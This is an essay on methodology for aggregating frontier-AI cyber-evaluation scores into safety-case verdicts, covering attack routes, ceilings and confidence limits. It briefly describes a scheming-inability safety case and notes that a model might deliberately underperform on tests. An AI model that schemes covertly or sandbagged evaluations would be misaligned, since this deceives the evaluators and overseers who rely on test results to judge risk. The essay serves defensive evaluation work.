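
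### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could build an inability argument for cyberattacks in four steps:

1. **Risk models.** The developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
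2. **Proxy tasks.** The developer picks tests that stand in for each danger. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, with pass marks based on how well different kinds of attacker would do.
3. **Evaluation settings.** The model may attempt the tasks by itself, with some help from an evaluator, or as an assistant to human participants.
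4. **Results.** The developer shows that the model did not raise the attacker to the next level of skill in any of these settings.

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. A model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous under the other risk models. Most steps also depend on a claim of completeness, for example that the developer has found all the relevant risk models. Nobody can list kinds of attack that do not yet exist, so the template covers those by monitoring after release.

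The template includes *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. One is that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly on. Another is that skills interact, so scores combined within or across sets of tasks may not reflect what the model can do in practice. The template gives no formula for combining the scores.

It also leaves an AND/OR question open. Goemans and colleagues describe the danger in their example as help with "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", but also as help with "discovering or exploiting" flaws. Suppose a model scores 0.7 for discovery and 0.2 for exploitation, and the threshold for each is 0.5. The low exploitation score rules out the danger if the attacker needs the model for both tasks, but not if help with either one is enough.

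### What it takes to rule out a threshold

A route works only if every stage succeeds, so an evaluator can rule it out by showing that one stage is very unlikely to succeed, even if the model is perfect at all the others.

To rule out a threshold, the evaluator has to show that every route is blocked. Suppose there are three routes with four stages each. Three low scores could rule out the threshold if each blocked a different route, and a single low score could do so if it were on a stage that all three routes need. But four low scores on stages that only one route needs would leave the other two open.

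A low score on one stage blocks an attack route only if the attack needs that stage and the attacker cannot get it done another way, such as by hiring someone. Reviewers found a weakness of this kind in a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case addressed *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

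Six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett tested the claim that both were necessary and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent millions of unintended orders to the market within 45 minutes. Each accident needed only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls. If a model could cause severe harm in the same way, a low stealth score would not rule that harm out.

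The reviewers also considered the low test scores moderate evidence that the model did not show top-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack that stealth in use. An evaluator making a cyber inability argument has to defend both the tree and the claim that a model that fails the test would also fail in a real attack.

### Which rule is cautious for danger scores

For a single attempt that must pass every stage, the minimum is the cautious choice, because the chance of passing them all cannot exceed the lowest stage's chance, however the stages depend on each other. This holds only if no stage score understates the true chance, so the evaluator should score each stage with a *ceiling*, a value that the true chance is unlikely to exceed, instead of an average test result.

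The product is usually lower than the minimum, so a safety case that uses it needs evidence about dependence, such as results showing that each ceiling still holds among attempts that have passed the earlier stages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make a similar assumption for campaigns of many attempts.

Alternative routes need a different rule. Suppose an attacker has three routes, with ceilings of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.25, and the threshold is 0.5.

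| Rule | Calculation | Result | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route | Highest of 0.2, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.25 | Missed |
| Independent-OR formula | 1 − (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.75) | 0.49 | Missed |
| Sum limit | 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.25 | 0.60 | Crossed |

The *sum limit* (the ceilings added together, capped at 1) is the highest possible probability that at least one route succeeds when we don't know how the routes depend on each other, if the ceilings are correct and the list of routes is complete. In 100 attempts, the three routes would succeed at most 20, 15 and 25 times. If each reached its ceiling and no two succeeded on the same attempt, 60 attempts would succeed. This could happen if each route worked against a different kind of network and the attacker could try all three.

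The independent-OR result is just below the threshold, so even a slight tendency for the routes to succeed on different targets would change the verdict.

Putting the two parts together gives a limit for the whole tree that needs no assumption about dependence:

chance of success ≤ sum, over all routes, of the lowest stage ceiling in each route

This limit can be much too high if the routes overlap. If all three routes in the example had to pass through a stage with a ceiling of 0.3, the chance of success could not exceed 0.3, and the model would fall below the threshold. An evaluator should therefore look for a shared necessary stage before adding the routes together.

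The source of each ceiling also matters. If the 0.25 for the third route came from multiplying two stage ceilings of 0.5, an evaluator with no evidence about dependence would have to replace it with the minimum of the two ceilings, 0.5. The third route would then reach the threshold by itself, and the sum limit would rise to 0.85.

### When a higher score means more safety

The minimum stops being cautious when the scores measure safety instead of danger. In the three-route example, the developer could instead score the chance that each route *fails*, which is at least 0.8, 0.85 and 0.75. The developer then needs the chance that all three fail, which is an AND of the three failures.

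| Rule for danger | Chance that an attack succeeds | Same rule for safety | Chance that every route fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route | 0.25 | Minimum | 0.75 |
| Independent-OR formula | 0.49 | Product | 0.51 |
| Sum limit | 0.60 | Sum of doubts | 0.40 |

Each row describes the same situation, and its two results add up to 1. An evaluator who applied the minimum to the safety scores, having learned that it is cautious, would get 0.75, the most reassuring of the three answers. The cautious answer is 0.40, which the *sum of doubts* rule gives by adding up the routes' chances of success and subtracting the total from 1.

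Layered safeguards need another rule, because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each of three layers stops 90% of attacks and they fail independently, together they stop 99.9%. If they all fail against the same attacks, they stop only 90%. The cautious assumption is therefore that the layers together stop no more attacks than the best single layer.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the product and the sum of doubts to part of the Goemans template. That part concerns whether a developer could respond to a new kind of AI-enabled attack within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. For illustration, they set their confidence in meeting these three deadlines at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and also assigned values to four supporting claims. The product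 of all seven values was about 0.2, while the sum of doubts gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0. They list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the sum of doubts is a valid lower limit even when the claims are not independent.

A comparison of rules for grading audits of AI agents shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an audit from 0 (least assurance) to 3 (most assurance) on each of three qualities: how independent the auditor is of the organisation, how few components the auditing system shares with the system it checks, and how hard the evidence is to tamper with. For all 64 combinations of grades, they calculated the chance that the audit would catch and report the kind of fault it was worst at finding. They then rescaled these chances and each rule's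 scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared them.

| Rule | Overstated assurance | Understated assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.2% of combinations | 4.7% |
| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Full marks or nothing | 0% | 35.9% |

The mean did badly because it let two high grades hide a zero. The product was more cautious than the minimum, as expected for scores of this kind. The last rule scores an audit 1 if it has top grades in everything and 0 otherwise, so it never overstates assurance but treats 63 of the 64 combinations as worthless. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the minimum because it shows which quality is weakest and understates assurance less often than the other rules that rarely overstate it. They chose the study's detection rates instead of measuring them, so the percentages describe their model and not real audits.

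Some systems combine a minimum with an average. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a scoring system in which higher scores mean safer responses. The system's worst-case setting takes the lowest score for each test item and then averages those scores across items. Suppose a model scores 100 and 20 on one item and 80 and 80 on another. An ordinary average gives 70 and the worst-case setting gives 50, although the worst response scored 20. Evaluators should therefore check which part of the calculation a "worst case" label covers.

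### From test results to ceilings

A model that fails every run has an observed success rate of zero, but its ceiling is higher. If a model fails all *n* independent runs, the ceiling, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is 0.26 for ten runs and 0.095 for 30.

An evaluator who needs several ceilings to hold at once must calculate each one at a higher confidence level. With three 95% ceilings, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. Dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the three keeps the total within 5%, and the formula for each ceiling becomes 1 − (0.05/3)^(1/*n*). The next table applies this to three routes, each with one necessary stage that the model failed in every run.

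| Failed runs per route | Ceiling for each route | Independent-OR formula | Sum limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 23 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

With 20 failures per route, the model stays below a threshold of 0.5 under the independent-OR formula but crosses it under the sum limit. With 23 failures per route, the sum limit also falls below 0.5. An evaluator can do this calculation before testing to find out how many runs the argument will need. Test runs often repeat the same few tasks, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs.

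These ceilings allow for chance, but not for a test that misses some of what the model can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that third parties have reportedly used better supporting software to get more cyber capability out of some models than developers found before release. A model might also deliberately underperform. For reasons like these, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behaviour found in testing as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and current tests as generally insufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

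Goemans and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to allow for imperfect testing. In the three-route example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the number of failures needed under the sum limit from 23 per route to 29. The evaluator should say how much the threshold was lowered and what the reduction covers, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether someone has already allowed for the same weakness elsewhere.

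### Skills that nobody tested

An evaluator should treat an untested sub-capability as possibly present. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues do this by assigning a ceiling of 1 to any stage they have not tested. The evaluator can also calculate the result with the missing score set to 0 and then to 1, to see whether testing the sub-capability could change the verdict. For example, if two skills score 0.8 and 0.5 and nobody has tested a third, the result ranges from 0 to 0.5 under the minimum rule and from 0 to 0.4 under the product rule.

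| Rule | Missing score is 0 | Missing score is 1 | Threshold of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 | 0.40 | Missed either way |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.50 | Undetermined |
| Best alternative | 0.80 | 1.00 | Crossed either way |
| Independent-OR formula | 0.90 | 1.00 | Crossed either way |

Under either AND rule, giving a stage a score of 1 has the same effect as leaving it out. A known but untested route with no low ceiling at any stage has a ceiling of 1, so the evaluator cannot rule out the threshold.

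For scores that measure safety, the cautious treatment is the reverse. Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade for independence at 1 out of 3 if an auditor cannot find out which components two systems share, on the principle that "unknown is not independent".

Evaluators can also leave a verdict open. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) graded the engineering of 30 publicly available AI agents on a scale with minimum requirements for each level. For 12 of them, the language models acting as judges had not seen the files needed to settle the level, so the team reported a range and called the result undetermined. The equivalent verdict in a cyber assessment is that the evidence cannot rule out a threshold crossing.

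### The case against the most cautious rule

The sum limit penalises thorough work, because each extra route an evaluator finds raises it. Suppose an evaluator finds ten routes, each with a ceiling of 0.06. The sum limit is 0.6, so the model crosses a threshold of 0.5, although the independent-OR formula gives 0.46 and the best route only 0.06. A less careful evaluator who found only five of the routes would get 0.3 and clear the model. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found the same problem with confidence in safety claims, where every additional uncertain claim lowers overall confidence. To be 95% confident in their seven-part fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part, whether the calculation multiplies the confidences or adds the doubts.

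An evaluator can reduce this penalty without giving up caution. They can apply the same upper limit to routes that share a necessary stage, and they can test several routes on the same targets to see how often the routes succeed together. If the evaluator has neither kind of evidence, the high result reflects a real gap in knowledge, which deleting routes would hide.

False alarms also affect defenders. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that the ability to find flaws in code lets defenders fix them before attackers can use them. In a challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 61%. Restricting such a system because of an overstated risk could leave in place flaws that attackers would later find by other means. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach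 AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI with offensive skills and should prepare for stronger attackers before those attackers fully appear.

This is a good reason to consider benefits when setting the threshold and deciding what happens after a model crosses it. A developer could give vetted defenders access to capabilities that it withholds from the public. It is a weaker reason to lower the estimate of what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues keep that estimate separate from the weighing of benefits, and assume that someone outside the safety case has already done the weighing and decided how much risk is acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that the thresholds for requiring an audit of an AI system balance reducing risk against enabling useful innovation, and that regulators be able to change them over time.

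A very cautious rule can also give different models the same result. If Irregular's three categories of skill were alternatives, the sum limit would be 1 for every model whose scores appear in this assessment, from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-6 Astra. A developer that saw only this result could not tell whether a new model was more dangerous than the last. It could use the cautious limit for the verdict and compare models with a separate estimate, such as the success rate on whole attacks.

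How cautious a rule should be depends on how much harm a missed danger would do compared with a false alarm. Suppose missing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, failing to act has an expected harm of 9*p*, and acting has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Acting therefore does less expected harm when *p* is above 0.1. Here *p* measures the evaluator's uncertainty about the verdict, not the success rate of an attack.

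Nobody knows exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but a range may be enough. If a miss is between 4 and 19 times as bad, acting becomes worthwhile at a probability somewhere between 0.05 and 0.2. A model with a 0.3 chance of having crossed the threshold would need safeguards anywhere in that range, but for a model with a 0.1 chance, the decision would depend on the ratio. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the same approach to decide how many committee members must agree to accept a proposal. It recommends strict screening for decisions such as releases and safety reviews, where wrongly accepting something has serious consequences.

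### A procedure for the verdict

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that methods for combining AI risks into an overall judgement are underdeveloped, so an evaluator cannot cite an accepted standard. The following procedure lets others challenge the choice of rule.

1. **Fix the tree and the rules before testing.** Record the routes, necessary stages, pass marks, number of runs and treatment of missing scores. Ask an outside reviewer to draw up a separate list of routes before seeing this one. If anyone changes the plan after seeing results, report the verdict under both versions, and recalculate any confidence limits that depended on the original plan. The rule can also be written as ordinary program code. *RAIL* (2026), a system that rates how ready an AI technology is for use, takes the lowest of several limits in this way. The code records which limit decided the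 result, and persuasive wording in the documents under review cannot affect the arithmetic.

2. **Test for the ability, not for the failure.** Barrett, Fox and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who notices that a chosen task is unusually hard and replaces it with an easier one. In an inability argument, failing an easy task is stronger evidence than failing a hard one. Use the best available tools and a realistic computing budget, then convert the results into upper confidence limits.

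3. **Report the result under every defensible rule.** Leave out a rule only if the evidence excludes its assumptions. For the three-route example, the report would give 0.25 for the best route, 0.49 for independent routes and 0.60 for the sum limit. At a threshold of 0.5, the cautious verdict is that the evidence does not rule out a crossing.

4. **Name the assumption that changes the verdict.** In this example, it is how often the routes succeed on the same targets. The three routes have up to 60 successes in 100 attempts between them. If more than ten of those were repeat successes on attempts that another route had already won, fewer than 50 attempts would succeed, and the model would miss the threshold. The developer therefore knows that the most useful next test is to try all three routes on a common set of targets.

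5. **Say who decides, and on what basis.** The evaluator can calculate the results and explain the assumptions, but someone with authority over the release has to accept the remaining risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect that person often to be an executive with limited technical knowledge, and recommend showing the main doubts visually. They also want people from outside the company to look for defeaters. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that the decision-maker also complete a signed-off statement of what they understand, what they do not, and whether the gaps matter. They would test whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them on anyone. For a cyber verdict,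 one suitable question would be what happens to the result if the attacker can replace the stage with the lowest score.
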